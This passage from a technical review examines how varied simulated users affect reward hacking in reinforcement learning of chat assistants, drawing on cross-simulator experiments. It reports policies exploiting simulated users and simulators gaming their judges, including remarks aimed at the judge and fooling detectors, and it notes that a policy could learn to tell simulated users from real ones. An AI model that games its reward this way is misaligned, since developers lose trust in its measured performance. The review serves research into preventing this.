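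Finally, varying the users should not stop a policy from exploiting wishes that many of them share. If the same share of users still wanted undeserved reassurance, giving them different jobs, ages and ways of speaking would not change the reward for it. Reducing that share should lower the reward for reassuring everyone, but a policy that recognises validation-seeking users could still reassure them. Adding simulated users with the same wishes can't reveal this failure, because the reassurance would satisfy them. A test has to compare the policy's replies with an independent judgment of what the user did or needed.

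## How variety is built in, and how much of it reaches the conversation

A designer can vary simulated users through their instructions, their opening messages or the model that plays them. If an outside judge applies the same criteria to every conversation, this changes how the users behave but not what is rewarded. In RLVER, the simulated user's feelings set the reward, so an impatient user may also give a long reply a lower score.

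### Seven ways to vary simulated users

| Method | Effect on behaviour | Effect on what users reward |
|---|---|---|
| Persona descriptions | Tone, background, patience | Only if the user assigns the reward |
| Sampled intents | Topics and requests | Yes, if the scorer takes the intent into account |
| Uncooperative behaviours | Tangents, typos, withheld details | Only if the user assigns the reward |
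| Real opening messages | The first message | None, apart from the intent behind the message |
| Higher sampling temperature | Random differences in wording | Random noise, but no lasting preference |
| Several underlying models | Habits of wording and reaction | Yes, if those models also assign the reward |
| Fine-tuning on real users' messages | How users write and when they stop | None, unless the fine-tuned model also scores |

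In one set-up, Suh and colleagues draw each simulated user's instructions at random from a small pool. The default user puts in little effort and sometimes makes mistakes. Others demand quick answers, misspell about one word in five, or ask for things the assistant can't do, such as checking their mailbox. These instructions describe uncooperative behaviour more than character, and they don't change the criteria for reward, because the same two judges rate every conversation for helpfulness. RLVER's scripts vary both behaviour and preferences, because each script also has rules for what raises or lowers the user's mood.

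*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) describes each simulated user with 23 numbers instead of written text. Some represent who the user is, some how the user tends to act, and some how the user currently feels, which can change with the situation. A separate setting controls whether the request is simple, complex or vague, so a designer can have the same person ask in different ways. Across eight such personas, the share of conversations that reached their goal varied by 15.8 percentage points. The personas therefore affected outcomes, though this doesn't show that real customers differ in the same ways.

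Intents can come from a list, like RLVER's eight hidden intentions, or from real conversations. Suh and colleagues had a language model summarise what each person wanted in about 301,000 WildChat conversations. Their judges see this summary, so a reply that earns a high score with one user may earn a low score with another. But users with different requests can still reward the same style of reply. A user who wants a shorter email and a user who wants a recipe may both reward flattery.

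Real opening messages prevent every conversation from starting with the same polished request, but the simulator writes every user message after that. Suh and colleagues suggest also starting from later points in real conversations and simulating only a few more turns. This would keep the simulator close to situations that people have produced. But a policy that sees only one or two further turns may never learn to ask questions that help later in the conversation.

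A higher temperature can vary a simulated user's otherwise fixed response to a phrase like "Please confirm all conditions", but it doesn't make the user consistently terse or sceptical. Suh and colleagues also raise the temperature slightly and sample again when their fine-tuned simulator repeats its previous message, starting from 0.7 and going no higher than 1.0.

When the models that play the users also assign the reward, using several of them varies the scoring as well as the users' behaviour. In the SAGE tests, for example, GPT-4o scored far more generously as the user than DeepSeek-V3 did. If a separate judge or a program assigns the reward, changing the model that plays the user affects only how that user behaves.

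Fine-tuning on real users' messages teaches a simulator how people phrase requests, follow up and end conversations. Suh and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the user's side of WildChat. Its perplexity on real users' messages it had not seen fell from 7.4 to 4.2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. The model can learn only the variety in its data, which are English conversations with two OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024.

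### The same persona for a whole group

Varied users create a problem for GRPO, which scores each conversation relative to the others in its group. If the group mixes easy and difficult users, GRPO rewards the policy for being paired with an easy one.

Suppose a patient user's conversations tend to score about three points higher than an impatient user's, and a good reply is worth one point more than a poor one. The policy gives each user one good reply and one poor reply:

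| Conversation | Reward | Advantage in one mixed group | Advantage in separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply, patient user | 8.5 | +1.26 | +1 |
| Poor reply, patient user | 7.5 | +0.63 | −1 |
| Good reply, impatient user | 5.5 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Poor reply, impatient user | 4.5 | −1.26 | −1 |

In the mixed group, training makes the poor reply to the patient user more likely and the good reply to the impatient user less likely. These errors would tend to cancel over many groups, because chance decides which conversation gets the patient user, but until then they would obscure the smaller difference in quality.

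Suh and colleagues therefore give all five conversations in a group the same persona and vary the persona only between groups. The same reasoning applies to intents, opening messages and underlying models, since any of these can make a conversation easier. Temperature is harder to control, because two copies of the same user can still write different messages by chance. A very random simulator therefore adds noise to the comparison.

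### Simulated customers compared with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared simulated users with people on 165 of the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. The researchers had 451 recruited people and 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 in every case.

The researchers combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The others cover how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's, and whether the assistant succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. For each behaviour, the score compares the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

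$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7. About 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people and proposed a different approach more than twice as often. In one task, the assistant opened the wrong booking. The human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the assistant to add bags to the booking anyway.

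These habits made the assistant look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators also rated it too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall performance by 18%. Training with such a model as the source of reward would therefore make tasks easier and inflate the reward.

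The human figures have limits because the participants were also playing a part and hadn't actually lost any luggage. The index also measures realism more than variety. It mostly compares average rates, so a simulator could score well by making every customer behave like the average one.

#### A persona prompt that overshot

The researchers then tried to close the gap by instructing GPT-5-mini, on 50 of the tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

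| Share of messages or words (%) | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite expressions | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words that come in the first two messages | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Messages with emotional language | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
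| Messages proposing another approach | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The new prompt made GPT-5-mini less polite and slower to reveal information, which brought it closer to people. But it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and it used emotional language less often than before, despite the instruction to show frustration. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Calibration also got worse, even though the simulator sounded more human in some respects. The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty and compared how often the assistant succeeded with people and with the simulator at each level. The average gap grew from 18 to 29 percentage points, so the simulator had become a poorer guide to how the assistant would do with people.

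This result comes from one prompt and one model, so it is a reason to distrust untested persona prompts but doesn't prove that they all fail. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports better results from generating personas by automated search instead of writing them by hand. A coding agent repeatedly revises a program that generates personas, keeping versions whose users seem human and cover a wide range of behaviour. Annotators who didn't know the source took these users for people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the default simulators, and training an assistant with them also raised its success with real users. The search probably worked better than intuition about what a difficult customer sounds like because it compared the resulting conversations with real ones.

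### One voice behind many personas

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sameness of simulated users to the kind of model that plays them. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text by a vast number of people. Developers then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests in a consistent, helpful voice.

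Write $u$ for the next message, $c$ for the conversation so far and $z$ for the kind of person who might be writing, including that person's mood and beliefs. The probability of a message is then an average over possible writers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

When the conversation reveals little about the writer, many values of $z$ remain possible, so a base model produces varied messages. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning collapses most of this range into one personality. A persona prompt restores only part of that range, because a few traits leave most of a person undefined. "A proud, impatient 41-year-old bookkeeper" fits thousands of people, and an instruction-tuned model tends to fill in the rest with its usual voice.

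To test this, they compared seven base models with the tuned version of each on five collections of dialogue, and had every model write eight continuations of the same conversation. On the Reddit conversations, the tuned models' continuations were consistently more alike in wording and meaning than the base models'. Their own text was also far more predictable to the tuned models than human text was, whereas the two were about equally predictable to the base models. MAUVE measures how similar two bodies of text are, with 1 meaning they are indistinguishable. Compared with human messages, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the tuned versions scored well below that.

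In a travel-planning task, tuned models playing the user also put three to seven times as many preferences into each message as people or base models did. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, the person and the base model said they were fine, while the tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and COVID precautions.

This is strong evidence that a tuned model's output varies little by default, but weaker evidence about a large pool of detailed personas. In the comparisons of wording, the tuned models received only a short instruction to continue as the user, with no character description. The study therefore doesn't show how much variety a script as long as RLVER's would restore.

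Base models sometimes wander off the subject, and in long conversations they can lose track of what the user wanted. Kang and colleagues propose having a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model pick one. The tuned model may not edit its choice, since editing would bring back its own style. In their tests, the pair kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and its sequences of requests and answers were closer to human ones than those of either model type alone. They also recommend replacing lists of traits with a long life story or samples of a real person's conversation. They did not train an assistant with these simulated users, so the effect on reward hacking is unknown.

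### Personas that fade during a conversation

Even a distinctive persona may not last the whole conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns of counselling. It also cites earlier work in which a model trained as a teacher persuaded its simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach.

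This kind of drift creates a serious opportunity for reward hacking. Suppose five copies of a student who prefers hands-on lessons talk to the policy, and the policy persuades one of them to like lectures. That conversation scores highest in its group, so GRPO reinforces the persuasion. The simulated students are still assigned many learning styles, but the policy has learned to move them all to the easiest one.

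Abdulhai and colleagues measured drift in three ways, with a language model as judge. One check compares each message with the persona description, another compares it with the user's earlier messages, and the last uses questions about the persona to see whether the user's apparent beliefs have changed. The main score is the share of the user's $T$ messages that fit the persona $P$:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t),$$

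where $J$ is 1 if the judge finds message $r_t$ consistent with $P$ and 0 if not. Before training, a small Llama model scored 0.82 as a student, 0.66 as a patient and 0.62 in open conversation. Its messages rarely contradicted one another in open conversation, so a user can sound coherent from line to line while no longer being the person in the script.

They then reversed the usual arrangement, keeping the assistant fixed and training the simulated user with PPO to raise this score. The score rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and inconsistency fell by more than 55% overall. Consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. The judge agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with one another, so the measure seems sound.

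However, the method could make users too rigid. A simulated patient who never feels better can't reward good counselling, and a simulated student who never changes their mind can't be taught to enjoy anything new. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their score may penalise justified changes. They tested the trained users with the original assistants, which had not been trained to change them. A policy rewarded for changing these users might still learn to do so over thousands of attempts.

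### Training simulators to pass as human

Researchers have also tried rewarding simulators directly for seeming human. The simulator is then being trained too, so it can learn to hack its own reward.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, call their method Turing-RL, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. The simulator sees one person's earlier messages, along with a summary of that person's habits, and writes the next message. A judge model compares this with what the person really wrote. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the human's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

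$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

Because of the cap, scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn about 0.67. Without it, a 7 would earn 1, and the simulator would be rewarded for seeming more human than the real person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in preliminary runs. A simulator can exaggerate traits the judge associates with people, such as slang or abruptness, well beyond what the real person would write.

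The cap limits this exaggeration but doesn't fully remove the incentive, since a 5 is still above the midpoint of 4. When human judges had to pick the real person's message, they chose the simulated one 50% of the time for Reddit comments and 57% for chat. Since a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time, 57% suggests that the simulated chat messages still differed from real ones in a way that appealed to the judges, though Wang, Zhang and colleagues count that figure as a success.

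Kang and colleagues explain why such rewards can also reduce variety. If a judge rates messages one at a time, a simulator scores highest by always writing the message that seems most human. Real people write a range of messages, some of which seem less human than others. Kang and colleagues recommend comparing whole collections of real and simulated messages, which makes it easy to spot a simulator that keeps repeating the same high-scoring message.

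Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw an extreme case of this collapse when they trained simulators for 23 tasks in *ODYSSIM*. When a judge subtracted points for each mistake, the simulator learned to give replies such as "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing to get wrong. In a social role-play task, 20–25% of outputs contained remarks aimed at the judge, for example that the relationship deserved a perfect score. A penalty for such remarks reduced them to almost zero, and a different scoring method with rewards for realistic length and wording stopped the "I'm fine" replies. The final model scored 93.2 on the Sim2Real measure of reactions to errors, compared with 93.5 for people. The lead researchers had also designed that test, though they did not train the model on its tasks.

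#### Staying on task as well

A simulator must also convey what its user wants. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that prompted models usually conveyed the user's request but sounded artificial, while fine-tuned simulators sounded more natural but often left out parts of the request. The paper's simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts from a model fine-tuned on WildChat and is then rewarded for conveying the full intent, ending the conversation at the right time and sounding natural.

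The simulator could easily earn the reward for conveying the intent just by paraphrasing its instructions. To prevent this, Gul and colleagues give it only a general version of the intent and score it against a more detailed one. They score naturalness with a detector, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When they left the detector unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so they retrain the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

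They also compared several naturalness rewards by how often the resulting conversations fooled at least one of three separate detectors:

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that fooled a detector (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0 |
| Detector that never changes | 11.3 |
| Language model rates each conversation | 14.0 |
| Language model compares it with a real one | 24.5 |
| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8 |

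A flawed reward for sounding natural was worse than no such reward, because the simulator learned to produce text that the scorer rated as human instead of writing the way people do.

By the study's strictest overall standard, a conversation was valid if it was well formed, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the user's intent and was classified as human by at least one detector. UserLM-2.0 met this standard in 46.2% of its conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, the fine-tuned one from Suh and colleagues, and 80.2% for real conversations. Most of the large improvement over the earlier simulator came from staying on task. Before reinforcement learning, a detector already classified the fine-tuned starting model as human 68.2% of the time.

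However, reinforcement learning apparently left UserLM-2.0 with more recognisable habits than its starting model. Gul and colleagues trained a separate detector to recognise each simulator. On average, these detectors gave the starting model's conversations a 25.3% chance of being real, but UserLM-2.0's only 9.4%. A detector trained on many simulators also identified UserLM-2.0 more easily than the starting model, and only a general-purpose tool for spotting AI-written text identified it less easily.

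A policy in training could learn to recognise such habits too. Kang and colleagues warn that a chat model able to tell simulated users from real ones may improve only with the simulated ones. As a safeguard, they suggest training the simulator against a detector that reads the chat model's internal activity, until that activity no longer differs between simulated and real users.

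## Experiments that varied how simulated users behave

A policy that has adapted to one simulated user's behavior should do worse when that behavior changes. Researchers can check this by training several policies the same way, each with a different simulated user, and then testing every policy with every user. Several experiments in 2026 used this method, called cross-simulator evaluation, to find out whether more varied users make reward hacking harder.

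### How a change of user exposes gaming

$R(A,B)$ is the average reward that a policy trained with user A earns in conversations with user B. A high $R(A,A)$ may mean that the policy has learned to help or that it has learned to exploit A. If it learned to help, $R(A,B)$ should also rise during training. If it learned tricks that work only on A, $R(A,A)$ keeps rising while $R(A,B)$ stalls or falls.

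With some simulated users, every policy scores high, so a fair comparison holds the test user fixed and changes only the policy. Suppose one policy is trained with user A and another with user B. They score 88 and 86 when tested with user A, but 70 and 80 when tested with user B. The first policy leads by two points with user A and trails by ten with user B, so at least part of its score with A must depend on A.

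The test can miss a trick in two cases. If the same language model plays both users, the trick may work on both. If the same judge scores every conversation, a policy that has learned to exploit the judge will score well with any user. A drop in score also does not prove that the policy learned a trick, because it may not have been trained with users who write like B. Either way, the policy is likely to do poorly with real users. Training with a wider range of simulated users would address the lack of practice, but a trick may also require a better reward.

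### A predictable user and a more random one

The simplest way to vary a simulated user is to raise its temperature. If a model at temperature 1 would choose between two words with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the odds at temperature $T$ are

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Suppose a simulated customer's choice of one word determines whether it mentions a delivery deadline, and at temperature 1 it mentions the deadline 60% of the time. At temperature 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the customer mentions the deadline 98% of the time. A policy that finds a phrase that makes a favourable reply slightly more likely than not can then get that reply almost every time.

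*LOGIGEN*, a paper mostly by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, tested whether policies exploit this. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer service tasks in two separate runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customers in both, at temperature 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. Throughout training, the researchers tested both policies on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with the customer played by either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1, which neither policy had trained with.

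The policy trained with predictable customers earned a higher reward in training and reached it sooner. Its test scores stayed high to the end when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but rose and then fell when GPT-4.1 did. In the retail tasks, its scores with GPT-4.1 peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, with no sign of this decline in the training reward. The policy trained with more random customers earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other policy.

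The argument for variety predicts this combination of lower reward in training and better results with new users. The LOGIGEN team call the failure "user-simulator hacking". They infer from the curves that the policy had learned phrases that reliably drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves would look much the same if the policy had only become used to a narrow range of replies. But continued training did harm, because the policy scored worse with GPT-4.1 as the customer than it had earlier in training.

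The reward in this experiment came from comparing database records, not from the simulated customer. The result therefore shows that a sound reward does not prevent a policy from adapting too closely to the simulated customer it trains with. The experiment did not directly test systems like RLVER, where the simulated user also sets the reward. More randomness in the user's behavior would make any single phrase less reliable there too, but if the underlying model tends to score compliments highly, it will still do so on average at temperature 1.0.

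Temperature also adds very limited variety, because it gives customers no lasting differences in character. LOGIGEN's main training runs also used temperature 1.0, so the experiment may show the harm of an unusually predictable customer more than the benefit of an unusually varied one. The team recommends that future work try several underlying models, random interruptions, varied personas and harder tasks.

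### Adding realism and personas step by step

Suh and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the most informative experiment on behavioural diversity. They trained the same small policy, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, with four different simulated users:

- a plain prompted simulator, which wrote all of the user's messages from a single description of a typical user
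- the same simulator, but with opening messages from real conversations
- the same again, but with a persona drawn at random for each group of conversations
- a fine-tuned simulator, which also started from real opening messages but had no personas

All four simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The training algorithm and the two outside judges that set the reward also stayed the same, so comparing the second simulator with the third isolates the effect of personas on behaviour. One training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations.

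#### Results on real tasks

Suh and colleagues first tested the policies on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations that were not in the training data. The policy reads the conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three models not used in training check the reply against about 11 task-specific requirements, and majority vote settles disagreements. In head-to-head comparisons, the policy whose reply meets more requirements wins, and a tie counts as half a win.

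| Simulated user in training | Requirements met (%) | Wins against the untrained model (%) | Wins against the policy one row up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | – | – |
| Plain prompted | 53.6 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| With real opening messages | 56.6 | 59.9 | 55.2 |
| With personas as well | 57.7 | 61.3 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5 | 68.4 | 58.5 |

Each win rate has a margin of error of just under three percentage points. Real opening messages and fine-tuning each brought a clear improvement. Personas brought no detectable improvement, since a win rate of 51.0% ± 2.8 is compatible with no difference.

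The fine-tuned simulator may have had some advantage on this test, because it was trained on WildChat, the collection from which the WildBench tasks are drawn. The policy trained with it gained most over the policy trained with the plain simulator in creative writing (12.9 percentage points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in mathematics and programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that those tasks depend mainly on whether the model can find the correct answer, while open-ended tasks depend on following what the user wants as the conversation develops.

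#### Results with unfamiliar simulated users

In the cross-simulator evaluation, Suh and colleagues tested every policy with all four simulated users and with a fifth that no policy had trained with. The fifth was a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The judges used in training scored the conversations, and the table shows the average score on a scale from 0 to 100. Columns show the user in training, and rows show the user in the test.

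| Test user | Untrained | Plain prompted | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The four trained policies scored almost the same with plain prompted users but very differently with fine-tuned users. The policy trained with the plain prompted simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator, 0.2 points behind the best policy, but trailed by almost ten points with either fine-tuned simulator. A developer who tested it only with the simulator used in training would have missed this gap.

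Here the personas did help, raising the score by 2.1 points with both fine-tuned users, from 78.2 to 80.3 with the first and from 74.7 to 76.8 with the second. The margins of error are 0.4 points or less, so the gains are unlikely to come from chance in the choice of conversations. With users who had real opening messages but no personas, the persona policy scored half a point lower than the policy trained with those users. The argument for variety predicts this small loss with familiar users and larger gain with unfamiliar ones.

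More difficult training conversations don't easily explain these gains. The untrained model scored 63.3 without personas and 63.1 with them, so the personas barely made the conversations harder for it.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much each policy's progress depended on its partner. The policy trained with real openings but no personas gained 23.5 points over the untrained model with its training users and 13.6 points with the second fine-tuned user, or 58% as much. With personas, the gains were 20.7 and 15.7, or 76%. The policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained as much with the new user as with its own. The percentages are approximate because a point from a generous user may not represent the same improvement as a point from a difficult one. They suggest that personas removed part of the dependence on the partner and that fine-tuning removed most of it.

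The fine-tuned simulator's success doesn't show whether variety or realism matters more, because fine-tuning changes both. Real users' messages are more varied than a prompted model's and more typical of the people the policy will talk to. The second fine-tuned user also resembles the first in its underlying model and training method, which favours the policy that trained with the first. But that policy also scored highest with all three prompted users, none of which it had trained with, so this resemblance can't explain its whole lead.

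One possible reason personas helped in this test but not on WildBench is that WildBench requires only a single reply to a conversation that someone else has already had, so it does not test whether a policy can keep an impatient or careless user on course. Suh and colleagues compared the fine-tuned policy with the real-openings policy turn by turn and found that the gap grew as conversations with fine-tuned users went on but stayed flat with prompted users. Practice with difficult users may likewise help mainly in later turns. Alternatively, the cross-simulator test may overstate the benefit of personas, because its two judges had also set the training reward and some of the 2.1 points could reflect those judges' preferences.

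#### Larger simulators

A stronger model might play the same persona more convincingly, so Suh and colleagues repeated the persona training with newer and larger Qwen models as the user, and also fine-tuned simulators of three sizes. The table gives the WildBench results.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met (%) | Wins against the untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 57.7 | 61.3 |
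| Personas, Qwen3, 14 billion | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Personas, Qwen3, 32 billion | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion | 60.7 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion | 64.8 | 75.0 |

Larger prompted simulators did not produce significantly better policies. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a person. Among the fine-tuned simulators, the largest produced a clearly better policy than the other two, and its policy beat the one from the 14-billion-parameter simulator in 56.8% of comparisons. The larger fine-tuned models were also better at predicting what real users write next. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced a policy at least as good as the one from the largest prompted simulator, which had more than four times as many parameters.

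All of these are open models of modest size by late-2026 standards, so the flat result for prompted simulators may not hold for the strongest current models. But the experiment shows that a developer can't assume a bigger model will make persona prompts more useful.

#### Results with people

In the study with 283 participants, each participant worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose their topics from a list so that they could write about something they knew. At each turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side. The participant picked the better reply, explained the choice and continued the conversation from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

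| Comparison | Preferred (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted over untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Fine-tuned over untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Fine-tuned over plain prompted | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the plain prompted simulator raised the judges' score by 20 points with that simulator, but people had no preference between the trained and untrained models. The judges alone can't explain this, because the same judges also rewarded the policy that people did prefer, and the difference came from the choice of simulated user.

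Cross-simulator scores ranked the policies correctly in this comparison but overstated how much the weakest one had improved. The plain policy scored 12 points above the untrained model when tested with fine-tuned simulated users, but human participants saw no improvement. The two tests covered different tasks, and the training judges may have rewarded qualities that the participants didn't value.

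Participants often described the plain policy's writing as stiff and full of bullet points, though some liked its thoroughness. They found the fine-tuned policy's writing more personal and more attentive to context, but sometimes too long or too literary. Participants judged which reply they liked at the time, and a policy could win some of these comparisons by flattering them. The two policies also shared one conversation, which continued from whichever reply the participant chose, so neither was tested on all the effects of its own earlier replies.

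The study is strong evidence that a more realistic simulated user leads to a policy that people prefer. However, the fine-tuned simulator differed from the plain one in both its training and its use of real opening messages. Suh and colleagues did not include the persona policy in the study, so whether adding personas to a prompted simulator has any such effect remains untested in this set-up.

### Evolved personas tested with people

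*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* trained a policy with varied personas and did test it with real people. An automated search had adapted the personas to human conversations. They include a distracted commuter and a sceptic who guards personal details, and each comes with practical instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message or answering only one question at a time.

The researchers trained two versions of Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on successful customer service conversations. The first version's training data contained only conversations with the default simulated customer, while the second's also included conversations with the evolved personas. Both versions were trained on the same amount of data for the same number of steps.

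They then recruited 36 people, who played customers in 239 chats without knowing which version they were talking to. An interface revealed the details of each case gradually, so participants could not paste everything into their first message.

| Outcome | Default customers only | With evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| Participants who thought the task was complete (%) | 56.0 | 62.6 |
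| Chats with unwanted actions (%) | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| Database and other tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The version with personas finished more tasks and did fewer things the customer had not asked for, but took slightly longer. If the chats were divided about equally, the seven-point difference in task completion is only a little larger than its standard error of roughly six points. The comparison within individual tasks looks stronger, with the persona version having about twice the odds of success. These results are moderate evidence that realistic variety in simulated users helps with real people.

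The experiment is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because both versions learned by imitating conversations that had already succeeded. A policy usually comes to exploit a simulator's weak points through thousands of rounds of trial and error, repeating whatever scored best, and neither version was trained that way. The benefit may therefore come from wider practice alone. The table also shows that people's own impressions can be a poor reward, since participants using either version thought the task was complete far more often than it was.

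The researchers also tested both versions with simulated customers that a different team had designed to be sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused. In relative terms, the version with personas completed 17% more retail tasks than the other version, and 8% more tasks when the test combined retail and airline tasks.

### A realistic user against nine new ones

*MIMESIS*, from Meta, reports the broadest cross-simulator test so far. Meta trained its nine-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, including some in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. It also trained the simulator to reproduce 13 awkward behaviours drawn from those conversations, such as judging replies by standards the user has not mentioned, gradually changing the requirements, and failing to answer a clarifying question.

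The researchers used the same method to train one policy with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. The reward depended on the task. They tested the policies in eight environments, three of them new to both, and with nine user models that neither policy had trained with. These included commercial models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and simulators from other research groups.

The policy trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the other policy. The gains ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than a nine-billion-parameter simulator, so this supports what Suh and colleagues found about size and shows that a capable prompted model is not necessarily a good simulated user for training.

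The policy was tested with nine different users, so it is unlikely to have benefited from the quirks of one of them. These users don't replace a test with people, because most language models share some habits, such as politeness and readiness to supply details. Like the Berkeley experiment, this one changed several things at once. The MIMESIS simulator is more realistic, more varied and probably less cooperative than GPT-5.5, and the effects of these differences can't be separated in this comparison.

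### More personas

Developers often cite the number of personas as evidence that their simulated users are varied. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) is one of the few studies that vary this number directly. It trains assistants that offer help unprompted, using simulated interactions with a large population of personas, and measures how well they choose when to speak and understand what a user prefers.

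Training on these interactions helped, but adding more personas did not bring proportional gains. The researchers conclude that a larger population helps most when it adds new activities, situations, ways of expressing preferences or reactions to the assistant, and much less when it repeats similar preferences across "superficially different personas". This is consistent with the averaging formula, which implies that when users' errors are correlated, the first ten or so users provide nearly all of the protection.

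The study measures how well assistants suit their users and does not test for reward hacking, so it doesn't show how many personas would prevent a trick from spreading. It does give a reason not to rely on the number of personas alone. The persona pool that helped in the Berkeley experiment contained only a handful of descriptions, but each made the user behave in a distinctly different way.

### More demanding users

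A varied pool usually contains some difficult users, so variety is easy to confuse with difficulty. In RLVER, Wang and colleagues at Tencent increased difficulty on its own by trying stricter users. These users were also more reserved, and a measure of how openly they expressed their feelings and needs fell from 78.6% to 63.6%.

Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO against either the default or the demanding users and tested each policy with both kinds of user. The table gives average final emotion scores.

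| Policy | Users in training | Tested with default users | Tested with demanding users |
|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking step | Default | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| With thinking step | Demanding | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Without thinking step | Default | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Without thinking step | Demanding | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with demanding users gave worse results in every comparison, even when the test users were also demanding. A policy that games its training partner should at least do well with that partner, so gaming does not explain these results. The policies had instead failed to learn much. Without a thinking step, the policy reached only 19.8 with default users, not far above the untrained model's 13.3.

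Wang and colleagues suggest that strict, reserved users give too little feedback while a policy is still exploring. The untrained model failed in 76% of its conversations with default users. If it fails in nearly all conversations with stricter users, its rewards barely vary and it has little to learn from. A policy that starts out stronger might still learn from these users. The thinking step seems to have helped by making the policy stronger at the start, since the policy that used it still reached 66.4.

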